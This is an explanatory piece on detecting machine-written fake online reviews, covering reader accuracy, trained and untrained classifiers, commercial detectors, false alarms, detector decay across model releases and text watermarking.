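If readers judged every review on the hypothetical site as they did in the experiment by Meng and colleagues, they would flag 17,900 of the 50,000 fakes and 324,900 other reviews. Their precision would be 5.2%, compared with 5% for reviews picked at random. A moderator who saw only the text would probably do no better, and a confident moderator would deserve no more trust than a hesitant one. Polling several readers would help only if they made different mistakes, but the strong link between star ratings and errors suggests that they tend to make the same ones.

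On a real site, however, people don't judge every review. They usually report something because a detail has struck them, and that detail may be worth checking. The closest evidence concerns books. Dibia studied 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers and found that 4.4% of them raised the suspicion that AI had written the book, as did 35.1% of those for books about generative AI. Some of these reviewers used "AI-generated" as a general complaint about shallow or formulaic writing. In other cases, several reviewers of the same book independently pointed to concrete evidence, such as chatbot responses left in the text or an author who did not seem to exist.

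A platform could sort reports about reviews by whether they include a claim it can check. The experiments suggest that "This sounds like ChatGPT" is very weak evidence. An investigator can check a report that a restaurant has never served the dish in the review, or that the same account reviewed dentists in four cities in one day. The platform should also be wary of using moderators' impressions as the correct answers when it trains or tests a classifier. The classifier could score well by treating praise as a sign of fakery, and the platform couldn't detect the mistake from its own figures.

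## Tests of classifiers trained on review text

A classifier trained on moderators' guesses would learn their mistakes, so researchers prefer to train on reviews whose origin they know. They use old reviews, which people must have written, and generate the fakes with a language model. Classifiers trained this way are often more than 97% accurate on unseen reviews of the same kind. Their accuracy on a real site is much less certain, because researchers made the fakes in nearly every test.

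### Building a classifier

*Ghostwriters of the Marketplace* (Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach, 2026) follows a typical procedure, apart from the fifth step, which a platform would add before using the result.

1. Collect human reviews. Schäfer and colleagues took 90,000 English reviews from Google, all posted before 2018 and between 100 and 300 words long.
2. Produce machine-written counterparts. A language model summarised each human review in a sentence or two. One of six other models or versions then wrote a new review from the summary, following one of 50 prompts and one of 117 tones, such as "formal". This gave 78,724 machine-written reviews.
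3. Divide the reviews. The classifier learns from 70% of them, the researchers use 15% to choose its best version, and they keep the last 15% for the final test.
4. Fine-tune a model. RoBERTa, released in 2019, is a language model for analysing text. It converts a review into a list of numbers, and a final layer turns these into a score. Training adjusts the model little by little so that machine-written reviews score higher and human ones lower.
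5. Set a threshold. The platform scores human reviews that it kept out of training and picks the score that only, say, 1% of them exceed.
6. Test the classifier on the reviews it has not seen.

The fifth step needs many human reviews. If 10 out of 1,000 exceed the threshold, the true false alarm rate could easily be from 0.5% to 1.8%. The step also needs reviews of the kind the detector will judge, because the best threshold can depend on the type of text. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, looked for the threshold at which each detector best separated human from machine text. For the commercial detector Pangram, which scores texts from 0 to 1, that threshold was 0.002 on restaurant reviews and 1.0 on excerpts from novels.

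A platform can also use two thresholds. In *A Hybrid RAG Framework for Deceptive Review Detection* (2026), a RoBERTa classifier labels a review by itself when its spam score is below 0.3 or above 0.7. It passes reviews with scores in between to a larger language model, along with similar examples. This saves money, but the classifier's confident mistakes never reach the larger model.

### Detectors that need no training

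Other detectors use no labelled examples. They measure how predictable a text is to a language model, on the theory that machine-written text tends to use more predictable words than human writing. The usual measure is perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens.

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a customer's very short review probabilities of 1/2, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256 and their geometric mean is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. If the customer replaces the last token with one that has a probability of 1/1,024, the perplexity rises to 16. A single word can therefore change the result for a short text. An average over the 45 tokens of a typical Trustpilot review is nearly five times as noisy as an average over 1,000 tokens.

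Binoculars, one of the better-known methods of this kind, uses two related language models. It compares how improbable the text is with how improbable one model's predictions are according to the other. This adjusts for passages where almost any next word would be improbable.

Agrahari, Kumar and Singh (2025), in *Can You Really Trust That Review?*, compared trained and untrained methods on DetectAIRev, their collection of 56,002 human reviews and 179,461 reviews written by seven models. The reviews cover e-commerce, hotels, films, tourism and restaurants. Binoculars was 89% accurate there, compared with 79% for an ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa. On three older collections of product, restaurant and hotel reviews, Binoculars was 50% to 51% accurate and RoBERTa was 76% to 83% accurate.

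Binoculars may have done so badly because of its threshold. On a balanced test, a detector that flags every review has an accuracy of 50% and an F1 score of 0.67 on machine text, and Binoculars had an F1 score of 0.66 or 0.67 on all three collections. A new threshold might have recovered some accuracy, but choosing one requires labelled reviews, so the method would no longer be entirely training-free.

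The method proposed by Agrahari and colleagues performed best in the comparison, with 98.3% accuracy on DetectAIRev. It treats each language model as an author with its own style. RoBERTa converts a few examples by each author into lists of numbers, which the program averages into a "prototype" for that author. The program then assigns a new review to the author with the nearest prototype. The platform needs only a few reviews from a newly released model to make a prototype for it. This could considerably shorten the recovery time after a release, provided the new model's style is distinct.

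Small differences between the methods deserve little weight, because several of the accuracies that Agrahari and colleagues report are higher than the F1 scores of both classes. In a two-class test, accuracy always lies between those two scores.

*Improving trust in online reviews* (Santos and Antonio, 2025) describes a 2023 method by Luo and co-authors that combines linguistic features with an estimated probability that AI wrote the text. *AI-generated fake review detection* (Luo, Nan and Li, 2026) addresses the same problem. For their own detector, Santos and Antonio compared 12 machine-learning models on hotel reviews and found that adding measures such as readability and sentiment improved accuracy significantly.

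### High scores on familiar reviews

Salminen and co-authors (2022) began the modern line of tests with *Creating and detecting fake reviews of online products*. They used GPT-2 to generate 20,000 Amazon reviews and fine-tuned RoBERTa to recognise them. The classifier was right about 97% of the time, compared with about 55% for people. Their conclusion that "machines can fight machines" was a fair summary of the results for GPT-2.

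That early result did not depend on a large model. In *Detecting AI-Generated Reviews for Corporate Reputation Management*, Loke and GC (2025) applied a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees, to four groups of text features. It reached 98.5% accuracy and 99.3% precision on reviews by GPT-3.5. If half the test reviews were machine-written, these figures imply a false alarm rate of about 0.6%. On the hypothetical site, where 5% of reviews are machine-written fakes, precision would then be about 89%.

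*Detection of AI-Generated Fake Reviews*, a master's thesis (Bade, 2025), reports accuracies of 99 to 100% for RoBERTa and a similar model on reviews written by versions of Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek. These reviews were easier to detect than GPT-2's. Schäfer and colleagues asked the models generating the fake reviews to sound as human as possible, but their classifier still had an F1 score of 99.98% on held-out Google reviews.

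| Test | Human reviews | Source of the machine-written reviews | Score on familiar reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salminen and co-authors | Amazon, 2018 collection | The researchers, with GPT-2 | About 97% accuracy |
| Loke and GC | Amazon, 2014 or earlier | The researchers, with GPT-3.5 | 98.5% accuracy |
| Agrahari and colleagues | Five kinds of review, from public collections | The researchers, with seven models | 98.3% accuracy |
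| Schäfer and colleagues | Google, before 2018 | The researchers, with six models | 99.98% F1 |

None of these machine-written reviews came from a forger. Researchers could instead collect suspicious reviews from a real site, but someone would then have to decide which ones a machine wrote. According to Schäfer and colleagues' survey of earlier datasets, Yang (2025) did this for Amazon and labelled 1,116 reviews by hand as AI-generated. Because readers are poor at identifying machine-written reviews, agreement with such labels is weak evidence that a classifier is right.

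### Unfamiliar models and unfamiliar reviews

Schäfer and colleagues also tested their classifier on reviews by Grok 4, Qwen3 and Phi-4, three models whose output was not in its training data. These models received the same prompts as before and wrote both Google reviews and health app reviews. The F1 score was at least 99.4% on every set, including the two with reviews of only 20 to 100 words.

In the paper's breakdown by model, many groups score just below 0.5. These scores appear to be averages of two F1 scores, one for human text and one for machine text. In a group with only machine-written reviews, a single mistake makes the human score 0, so the average falls below 0.5 even if the classifier catches nearly everything. Schäfer and colleagues interpret some of these scores as failures on half the texts, which cannot be right because the overall score on the same texts is 99.98%.

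On this reading, doubling a group's score gives *F*, the F1 score for the one class present in that group, and the share of its texts classified correctly is *F*/(2 − *F*). For the short Google reviews, this formula gives a catch rate of about 97% for Qwen3 and more than 99% for the other two models, with a false alarm rate below 0.1%. These rates roughly reproduce the overall score, which supports the reading.

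The classifier did much worse on film reviews from RAID, a public benchmark of human and machine text, with an F1 score of 40.6%. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that the subject of a text matters more than the model that wrote it, because the classifier missed film reviews by Mistral even though its training data included text from a Mistral model.

The same recalculation suggests instead that the classifier had probably learned the style of models tuned to follow instructions, since all six models in its training data were of that kind. It caught all the film reviews by ChatGPT and GPT-4 and at least 99% of those by the chat versions of Llama and Mistral, but only about 6% of those by the Mistral version not tuned for chat and 5% of GPT-2's. Cohere's chat model was a partial exception, with 64% caught. A forger today would almost certainly use a model tuned for instructions, so the catch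 rate in practice would probably be higher than 40.6%.

More worryingly, the classifier wrongly flagged about 12% of the human-written film reviews, compared with almost none of the human-written Google reviews. At the 12% rate, it would wrongly flag 114,000 reviews on the hypothetical site. Even if it caught all 50,000 fakes, only 30% of the reviews it flagged would be fake. A classifier trained on RAID's news articles did even worse, labelling every Google review in the test as machine-written.

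Broader training data solved much of this problem. When Schäfer and colleagues trained one classifier on Google reviews, film reviews, news and Reddit posts together, its F1 score was above 95% on each. *Identification of E-Commerce Fake Reviews Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (Li and Yang, 2025) also reports that a classifier for Chinese shopping reviews stayed accurate across products, models and prompts. A platform has an advantage because it can train a classifier on its own customers' reviews instead of using one trained elsewhere.

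Classifiers can do worse on new models even when the subject and the prompts stay the same. *Sem-Detect* (2026) tested a classifier on scientific peer reviews, the reports that researchers write on one another's papers. It caught 91% of fully machine-written reviews from familiar models but 67% of those from unfamiliar ones, and 65% when the prompts changed as well. The task was harder than Schäfer and colleagues', because the classifier also had to recognise human reviews that AI had polished. Still, the result is a reason not to count on 99% for the next model.

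### From the laboratory to a review site

Before chatbots became common, *Confounds and overestimations in fake review detection* (Soldner, Kleinberg and Johnson, 2022) investigated whether the way researchers collect fake reviews inflates detection scores. A classifier uses any difference between the fake and genuine reviews it is trained on, including differences researchers created by accident.

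Prompts are one source of such differences. One of Schäfer and colleagues' prompts asked for emotional language and suggested phrases such as "It made me feel". On average, their machine-written reviews contained about 21 more punctuation marks and 42 more distinct words than the human ones, perhaps largely because they were longer. If the punctuation counts for each kind of review followed a bell curve, and the two curves were equally wide, a detector that only counted punctuation marks would have an AUROC of about 0.88. A forger could avoid this difference by generating short reviews.

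Loke and GC avoided a difference in length between real and fake reviews by asking for each fake to be as long as the review it was based on. But they gave every request the same form and generated all 1,500 fakes in about half an hour on one day in May 2023. They also began each fake with the first 20 words of the real review. This made the test harder in one respect, because a person had written part of each "machine-written" review, but it also made each fake switch writers after 20 words, which no forger would have a reason to do.

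The human reviews also differ from today's, because researchers choose old ones to be sure that no chatbot wrote them. As a result, a classifier may learn to associate old products and expressions with people, and nobody measures its false alarm rate on current customers, some of whom have probably picked up phrases from chatbots.

Researchers also leave out many ordinary reviews. Schäfer and colleagues used reviews only from people who had posted at least ten, which excludes the new accounts that a platform has most reason to check. Loke and GC dropped the shortest quarter of Amazon reviews, those of 33 words or fewer. The average Trustpilot review, at 33 words, would also have been excluded. Schäfer and colleagues report encouraging results for reviews of 20 to 100 words, but do not report separate results for the lower end of that range.

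Most of these tests treat each review as written by either a person or a machine, but many real reviews involve both. *The Impact of LLM-Generated Reviews on Recommender Systems* (Ziv, Unger and Geva, 2026) distinguishes reviews that customers refine with AI from those that a platform generates itself.

The closest evidence on whether a detector can recognise such mixed reviews comes from peer review. In *PeerReveal*, Li, Duarte and Li (2026) built a detector to separate fully machine-written reviews from those in which AI only reworded a person's judgement. It compares the claims in a review with those in AI-generated reviews of the same paper. Its F1 score, averaged over the classes, was 70.5% with ordinary training and 82.4% when the training data also included examples from a small model tuned to produce difficult reviews. A shopping site could generate its own reviews of a lamp and make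 the same comparison, but a short review such as "bright, cheap, arrived on time" contains few claims to compare, and an honest buyer might make all of them.

### Commercial detectors

Companies that sell detectors train them on far more varied text than most academic teams can collect, and they tend to advertise very high accuracy. Jabarian said on the Chicago Booth Review podcast episode *Can You Catch AI-Written Reviews?* that the companies selling the detectors he looked up claimed 99% success, and that a buyer could not check this without running a benchmark.

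He and Imas ran a test on 1,992 human texts from before 2020, including 200 Amazon reviews and 100 restaurant reviews. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, each wrote a counterpart to every text. The Amazon reviews averaged about 80 words and the restaurant reviews about 133. The ranges in the table cover the four models.

| Detector | Amazon: catch rate | Amazon: false alarms | Restaurants: catch rate | Restaurants: false alarms |
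|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 99.5–100% | 0.5% | 98–100% | 0.8% |
| Originality.ai | 98–100% | 1.7% | 96–100% | 2.2% |
| GPTZero | 95–99.5% | 2.4% | 93–98% | 1.0% |

Jabarian and Imas got these very good results from detectors they had not trained on their own fakes. An older open-source detector trained on GPT-2's output did far worse, with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.78 on the same Amazon reviews.

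The results are probably somewhat too favourable, because Jabarian and Imas chose each threshold on the same texts they used for the test. The number of reviews is also small. A false alarm rate of 0.5% on 200 reviews is a single mistake, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.8%. On the hypothetical site, Pangram's precision would be about 91% with a false alarm rate of 0.5% and about 65% with a rate of 2.8%.

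Jabarian and Imas tested 160 human-written texts of under 50 words, spread across their six genres. Pangram's false alarm rate was zero in most genres and 2.5% for restaurant reviews, and its AUROC stayed above 0.96. GPTZero's AUROC fell to 0.78 in one genre. Originality.ai did not score some of the texts because they were too short. These results are the best evidence that detection can work on reviews of ordinary length, but they come from a few dozen reviews at most.

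Pangram charged an average of $0.0016 to check a short passage, or $1,600 for a million. That is about 60 times the $27 it cost to generate a million short reviews at 2024 prices, but a tiny fraction of the $5 million of purchases in the earlier illustration. A platform that can make forgers pay for accounts can therefore easily afford to check the text too.

### Who gets the false alarms

A detector's false alarms may fall mainly on certain customers, which an average rate doesn't show. A detector that treats predictable wording as a sign of machine writing will tend to flag people who rely on common words and phrases, as many do in a second language. In 2023 Liang and co-authors reported that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of 91 English-test essays by non-native speakers, but few essays by American schoolchildren. Some later tests of ZeroGPT and GPTZero on academic writing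 from different language backgrounds also found high false alarm rates.

The early results may not apply to current detectors. Jabarian and Imas criticize earlier independent tests in general for using obsolete tools, and the false alarm rates they measured are far lower. A low overall rate also limits how high the rate can be for any large group. If non-native speakers write 10% of the honest reviews on a site and the overall false alarm rate is 0.5%, the detector wrongly flags at most 5% of their honest reviews, even if all its false alarms fall on them.

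Five per cent would still be ten times the average, and Garland's objection that an average can hide such a gap still holds. Jabarian and Imas grouped their results by genre, length and model, but not by the writer's first language, which the public collections that supplied their human texts seldom record. So the newer detectors may have solved most of the problem for reviews, but nobody has shown this.

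Besides non-native speakers, professional writers and customers who leave short, generic reviews such as "Great product, fast delivery" risk being falsely flagged. When the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, tested detectors on human writing, some cleared every text and others flagged every one, as The Decoder reported in *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing*. The Guild argues that polished professional prose resembles AI output because models learned from it. Agrahari and colleagues list "generic brevity" among the main causes of their detector's errors, and *A Hybrid RAG Framework for Deceptive Review Detection* prompts its language model to treat generic or repetitive text as spam.

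Customers who write in a second language have more reason to draft with a chatbot, so better text detection would flag more of their honest reviews.

A platform can measure how often its detector wrongly flags its own customers' writing by testing it on reviews posted before ChatGPT appeared, since nearly every flag on those would be a false alarm. Before removing any reviews, it could compare the rates across countries, review lengths and levels of fluency to find out whose reviews the detector wrongly flags most often.

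## Tests across successive model releases

A platform can keep using old reviews to measure its false alarm rate, but a measured catch rate applies only to the models tested. The most direct evidence on how new models affect detection comes from Nakajima and Mizuno, who tested detectors on scientific abstracts rather than reviews. Most new releases did little to weaken the detectors, but two made the catch rate collapse. Both times, retraining on the new model's text restored it.

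### Four ways to maintain a detector

Nakajima and Mizuno took 4,000 abstracts that the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published between 2009 and 2018, well before ChatGPT. They had 23 model versions released between June 2023 and August 2026 rewrite each abstract. Fourteen of the versions were from OpenAI, five from Alibaba and four from Meta. Each model first reduced the abstract to a list of key points and then wrote a new abstract from the list.

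Each detector was a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on 3,164 human abstracts and one rewrite of each. Its threshold was set so that it flagged 1% of other human abstracts.

They compared four maintenance routines, each using only text from the company whose model was under test:

| Text used for training | Catch rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|
| The version under test | Median 99.9% |
| That version and all earlier ones | Median 99.3% |
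| Earlier versions only | At least 85.5% for 18 of 20 versions, 26.6% for GPT-5, 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer |
| The company's earliest version only | Frozen at GPT-4: at most 0.6% from GPT-5 onward. Frozen at Qwen2.5: 86% for Qwen3.8 |

The third routine is the realistic one on the day of a release, when forgers can already use the new model but nobody has trained a detector on it. This routine did worst on Muse-Glimmer, which Meta released in August 2026 for anyone to download. By contrast, when the test used Meta's previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, detectors trained only on its predecessors caught 99.2% of its rewrites.

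Detection worked for several releases and then failed at one, rather than declining gradually as models improved. Detectors trained on data that included GPT-5's rewrites caught at least 85.5% of the rewrites by each later OpenAI version not in their training data. A detector's age alone is a poor guide to when it needs retraining, since the one whose training stopped at Qwen2.5 still worked fairly well on a model released almost two years later.

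The two collapses also occurred with a simpler detector than RoBERTa. A detector based on word frequencies, trained only on earlier versions, caught 4.4% of GPT-5's rewrites and 1.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. Catch rates were also low with two other prompts, between 5.8% and 15.3% in a smaller version of the experiment.

Loosening the threshold to a 5% false alarm rate raised the catch rate to 57.9% for GPT-5 and 14.0% for Muse-Glimmer. On the hypothetical site with 50,000 machine-written fakes among a million reviews, that change would catch about 15,700 more GPT-5 fakes but wrongly flag 38,000 more of the other reviews.

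Even an up-to-date detector caught lightly edited text less often. Its median catch rate was 75.9% when the prompt asked the model only to improve the text's clarity and coherence, compared with 97.3% for the main prompt in an experiment of the same size. A customer who asks a chatbot to tidy up a draft review makes a similar request, so a text classifier would probably miss more of these reviews than of those written entirely by a model.

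### Why some releases break detectors

Models differ in the words they favour, and Nakajima and Mizuno suspected that this explained the failures. They counted how often each word appeared in each version's rewrites and compared the resulting frequencies, *P* and *Q*, for every pair of versions. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD):

JSD = ½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*)

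Here *M* is the average of *P* and *Q*, and the sums run over all words. The result is 0 if both versions use each word at the same rate and 1 if they have no words in common. Suppose two versions use only the words "great" and "superb". If one uses "great" 75% of the time and the other 25% of the time, the JSD is about 0.19.

The further apart two versions were in vocabulary, the worse a detector trained on one did on the other. The rank correlation across the 253 pairs was −0.85, where −1 would mean the two orderings were exact opposites. It was still −0.80 after controlling for the time between releases, the company and the length of the text. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer differed most in vocabulary from their nearest predecessors at the same company.

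Nakajima and Mizuno suggest using this distance as an early warning, since it requires only a sample of the new model's text. But they give no cut-off, and they calculated the correlation on the same 23 versions in which they had seen the failures. A maintainer who has the sample can also run the old detector on it and measure the catch rate directly, so the distance is probably more useful for explaining a failure than for discovering one.

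How well a detector worked on another model's rewrites depended more on the models' generations than on the companies that made them. A detector trained on the November 2024 version of GPT-4o caught 99.5% of the rewrites by Meta's Llama 3.3, a model from about the same time. A detector trained on GPT-4 caught 0.2% of the rewrites by GPT-5.4.

Detectors trained on newer models also missed text from older ones. Those trained on the three versions of GPT-5.6 caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. A detector's maintainer therefore cannot simply replace old training text with new, because a forger can go back to an older model, and no company can withdraw a model the forger has already downloaded.

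### The cost of covering every version

One way to cover all 23 versions is to run 23 detectors side by side and flag a text if any of them flags it. This caught at least 98.6% of each version's rewrites, but it also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. If the detectors had made their mistakes independently, they would have flagged about 21%. At a rate of 11.9%, the hypothetical site would still wrongly flag 113,000 reviews.

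The other way is to train a single detector on a mixture of all 23 versions. That detector flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts and had a median miss rate of 2.8%, but it missed 33.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Nakajima and Mizuno had trained every detector on the same number of rewrites, so each version supplied only about 140 examples to the mixture. When they used all the available rewrites instead, the detector missed even more, 37.9%.

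A maintainer has a better option than either. Nakajima and Mizuno also gave the 23 detectors a common threshold, chosen so that together they would flag about 1% of human abstracts:

| Screen | Human abstracts flagged | Muse-Glimmer rewrites missed |
|---|---|---|
| 23 detectors, separate thresholds | 11.9% | 1.4% |
| 23 detectors, common threshold | 1.1% | 16.4% |
| One detector trained on the mixture | 0.8% | 33.8% |

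With the common threshold, the median catch rate across versions was 99.3%. A platform would have to run 23 small models on every review and add another after each release, but it would not have to choose between flagging one in eight honest texts and missing a third of Muse-Glimmer's texts.

Training on models from all three companies also reduced one of the two sharp drops in detection. Detectors trained on all the rewrites from 12 to 22 earlier versions caught 33% to 56% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, compared with 3.8% for the detector trained on Meta's models alone. The mixture made no difference for GPT-5, where a detector trained on the 11 earlier versions caught 26.7% of rewrites.

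### A commercial detector

Nakajima and Mizuno also tested Pangram, the commercial detector that did best on reviews in Jabarian and Imas's comparison. It flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts. Its miss rate on rewrites ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer. Nakajima and Mizuno counted a rewrite as missed only if Pangram labelled it fully human-written.

Pangram's misses were not significantly related to a model's release date. Detectors trained on earlier OpenAI models had failed on GPT-5, but it was the easiest version for Pangram to detect, presumably because the company had trained on GPT-5 text by then.

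At these rates, if all 50,000 fakes on the hypothetical site came from Muse-Glimmer, Pangram would catch about 10,100 of them and wrongly flag about 190 other reviews. About 98% of its flags would still be correct. The platform would receive few complaints from honest customers and could easily fail to notice the 39,900 fakes Pangram missed.

These miss rates are much higher than the 0–2% that Jabarian and Imas found for reviews. One possible reason is that Jabarian and Imas chose the threshold that best separated human from machine-written text, while Nakajima and Mizuno used Pangram's default, which is evidently set to flag human writing very rarely.

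Another possible reason is that rewriting keeps part of the human original. Of the 23 versions, those by Muse-Glimmer and Qwen2.5 were closest in meaning to the original abstracts, and the detector trained on the mixture missed those two most often. GPT-5's version was the furthest in meaning, and Pangram caught it most often. Three versions are too few to prove this explanation, but a model that invents a review from scratch has no human text to preserve, so fake reviews by Muse-Glimmer may be easier to catch than its rewritten abstracts.

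### Newer does not always mean harder

Other studies also found that a detector can work on text from newer models or versions than those it was trained on. In *M4* (2023), a classifier trained on ChatGPT's answers to Reddit questions from March 2023 still recognised its answers from September. Kristanto and colleagues trained a combination of three detectors on text by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and it was 94.2% accurate on a test that included paraphrased text and text by GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

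In *LLMTrace*, Tolstykh, Tsybina and colleagues (2025) examined whether newer models are harder to detect. They collected English and Russian text, including reviews, from 38 models and tested how well two detectors could find the machine-written passages in documents that people had partly written. They concluded that release date did not seem to matter once they accounted for the oldest models also being small and seldom appearing in the training data. Before they accounted for this, newer models looked easier to detect, and one detector's F1 score rose by 0.11 for each year of release date. Tolstykh and colleagues warn against attributing this trend to newness.

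A separate test of whole documents left one family of models (DeepSeek, Mistral or Llama) out of the training data at a time. The F1 score on the missing family never fell by more than 0.011. When trained on varied data, the classifier apparently learned features that many models share.

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2025) reported less encouraging results in *EvoBench*. They tested 14 detection methods on 29 versions from seven model families and found that all of them struggled with changes between versions. The AUROC of Fast-DetectGPT, a detector that needs no training, fell from 0.91 on a March 2024 version of Claude Haiku to 0.65 on one from October. If its scores for human and machine text followed bell curves of equal width, its catch rate at a 1% false alarm rate would have fallen from about 33% to 4%. They also found that the more advanced models in a family tended to be harder to detect.

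A detector's score can be stable across model versions but still low. *WAVEDETECT* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) used the same collection to test a detector trained only on older models. Its AUROC varied by less than 0.01 between versions of GPT-4o, and by up to 0.07 for Claude Sonnet and 0.09 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. But the average for GPT-4o was only 0.85, which left little room for a drop. On the same assumption, that score means catching about 20% of machine text at a 1% false alarm rate.

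The favourable results fit with those of Nakajima and Mizuno, whose detectors also coped with 18 of 20 new versions. These other studies name only models that predate GPT-5, so none of them tested a detector across either break. Yu and colleagues recommend training on the first version of each family, which improved performance on later versions and reduces the need for retraining. That approach would have worked well for Qwen but would have failed completely for OpenAI's models by August 2025.

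### Human writing changes too

A detector can also become less accurate because people start to write differently. It may catch the same share of machine-written reviews while flagging more and more honest authors. This is hard to measure because few texts since 2022 are certain to be written by humans.

In *Hitting a Moving Target*, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) imagined that language models had become common after 2010. They trained a detector on human abstracts from 2010 and machine-written counterparts, then tested it on single sentences from later abstracts. The share of human sentences it wrongly flagged as machine-written rose from 14.1% for abstracts from 2010 to 26.6% for those from 2020.

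These false alarm rates are far too high for any platform, partly because the texts were so short and Ren and colleagues did not set the threshold to keep false alarms low. The near-doubling is more informative than the rates themselves. If a review detector's false alarm rate started at 1% and rose by the same proportion, it would wrongly flag about 8,400 more reviews on the hypothetical site after ten years.

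Estimates of the overall share of machine-written text also became less accurate. One widely used method put the share of machine-written sentences at 2.3% for 2010 and 15.1% for 2020, although the true share was close to zero in both years.

Ren and colleagues propose test-time adaptation, which means retraining a detector on the unlabelled texts that it is currently receiving. It exploits the fact that a new model's texts resemble one another. When the machine text has changed, their main method works roughly as follows:

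1. The program takes a stock of texts known to be human and a batch of incoming texts of unknown origin.
2. It trains a classifier to separate the stock from the batch. The human texts in the batch look like the stock, so the classifier gives them similar scores. The machine texts share features that the stock lacks.
3. From the scores, it estimates how much of the batch is human. It leaves that share of the batch, the most human-looking texts, out of the next round of training and repeats the process.

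When the human text has changed instead, the program starts from a stock of known machine text.

The method worked well on unfamiliar models. A conventional detector trained on sentences from Llama 3.3 caught 55% of those written by gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model. The adapted detectors did about as well as detectors trained on the model being tested, which nearly always caught more than 89%. In the experiment with human writing, the false alarm rate rose from 9.8% to 10.2% for one adapted detector and from 8.9% to 14.1% for another.

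The detector that coped best with changes in human writing was worse at catching machine text. Each form of the method also assumes that one kind of writing has stayed the same, but on review sites the customers and the models are changing at the same time. Honest reviews of a newly launched gadget would also differ from older human reviews and resemble one another, so a platform would have to check that the detector had not learned to flag reviews simply for mentioning the gadget.

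### Decay on reviews

Far less research has examined reviews. *Analysis of concept drift in fake reviews detection* (Mohawesh, Tran and colleagues, 2021) tested fake review classifiers on four real-world datasets and found a strong negative correlation between their performance and how much the reviews had changed over time. The study predates ChatGPT, so detection evidently worsened over time even before forgers had modern language models. The correlation does not show how much accuracy a platform would lose in a year.

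*Online detection and infographic explanation of spam reviews with data drift adaptation* (2024) presents a system that adapts to such changes as reviews arrive. It distinguishes data drift, in which the incoming reviews change (customers begin to review air fryers, for example), from concept drift, in which the relation between reviews and labels changes too. Concept drift occurs, for instance, when gushing praise that used to come mainly from paid writers also starts to come from honest customers who draft with a chatbot. A program can detect data drift by testing whether recent reviews differ from earlier ones by more than chance. Detecting concept drift requires some recent reviews with reliable labels, which are the hardest thing for a platform to get.

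Neither study follows a detector of machine-written reviews from one model release to the next. The closest test is by Schäfer and colleagues, whose classifier caught about 97% or more of the short reviews written by three models it was not trained on, all older than GPT-5. Its performance on GPT-5 or Muse-Glimmer is unknown. Reviews give a detector less text than abstracts do, which should make any failure on a new model worse. However, Tolstykh and colleagues found that machine-written passages were easier to locate in reviews than in stories or articles.

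### After each release

For a platform with its own classifier, these results suggest a routine:

1. Generate reviews with the new model, using varied prompts and the lengths that customers really write. At GPT-4o mini's 2024 price, 4,000 short reviews would cost about 17 cents.
2. Run the current detector on them at its current threshold. For most releases the catch rate will probably be acceptable, and the work can stop there.
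3. If it has collapsed, add the new reviews to the training data, keep the old ones and retrain.
4. Set the threshold again on human reviews, including recent ones whose origin the platform has good reason to trust.
5. Check the catch rate on every earlier model that forgers could still use, since covering a new one can weaken detection of the others.

Detectors can be trained quickly and with few examples. Ren and colleagues trained one of theirs in about 20 minutes on a single graphics processor. With only 396 human abstracts and as many rewrites, the detectors in Nakajima and Mizuno's smaller experiment had a median catch rate of 97.3% on the model version they were trained on, though the lowest was 74.3%.

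In practice, updates have taken much longer than 20 minutes. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on March 5, 2026, Ren and colleagues found that Pangram flagged only 34% of abstracts written by GPT-5.4, although it was nearly perfect on older models. Pangram reported catching 99.5% of GPT-5.4's text at the time. Ren and colleagues could not explain the difference, but they suspect their prompts or the length of the texts. A new version of Pangram did much better in May, two to three months after GPT-5.4's release, but by then OpenAI had released GPT-5.5. Muse-Glimmer came out in early August, and the version of Pangram that missed four-fifths of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites was still the default in September.

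The two collapses that Nakajima and Mizuno found came a year apart. If each took ten weeks to repair, a detector would be badly behind on one model for about a fifth of the time, compared with half in the earlier illustration. But a forger can choose when to post and which model to use, so an average over the year overstates the protection. Deliberate rewriting lowers catch rates further, whether or not the model is new.

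A platform can limit the damage by running the updated detector over reviews that the old one let through. Fakes posted before the update would then stay up for weeks instead of indefinitely, although many shoppers would already have read them.

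## Watermarks and legal duties to mark AI text

A watermark could spare a platform much of the detector retraining that follows a new model's release. It is a statistical pattern added as the model writes, and anyone with the right key can test for it. The pattern comes from the key rather than the model's style, so the test should also work on the company's next model if the company keeps marking its text. Since August 2026, EU law has required AI companies to mark their models' text. However, most reviews are too short for a reliable test, and forgers can choose a model that leaves no mark.

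### How a key leaves a pattern

A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) describes a simple way to leave a pattern in these draws:

1. A program combines a secret key with the token just written and uses the result to produce random numbers.
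2. With these numbers it splits the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a fixed share γ of the tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest. The split changes from one position to the next.
3. It adds a fixed amount δ to the score of every green token. The model then draws from the adjusted probabilities.
4. Later, a tester with the key recreates the split at each position and counts the green tokens. In text by a person, about a share γ of the tokens should be green.

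If a model is equally likely to call a lamp "great" or "superb", and only "great" is green, setting δ = 2 raises the probability of "great" from 50% to 88%. But if the model assigns a 99.9% probability to "money" after "good value for", and "money" is red, that probability falls only to 99.3%. The watermark therefore rarely forces a wrong word, but it also leaves almost no trace where the wording is predictable. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), which audits a commercial model from outside, makes the same point about near-certain choices. Reviews contain many such stock phrases.

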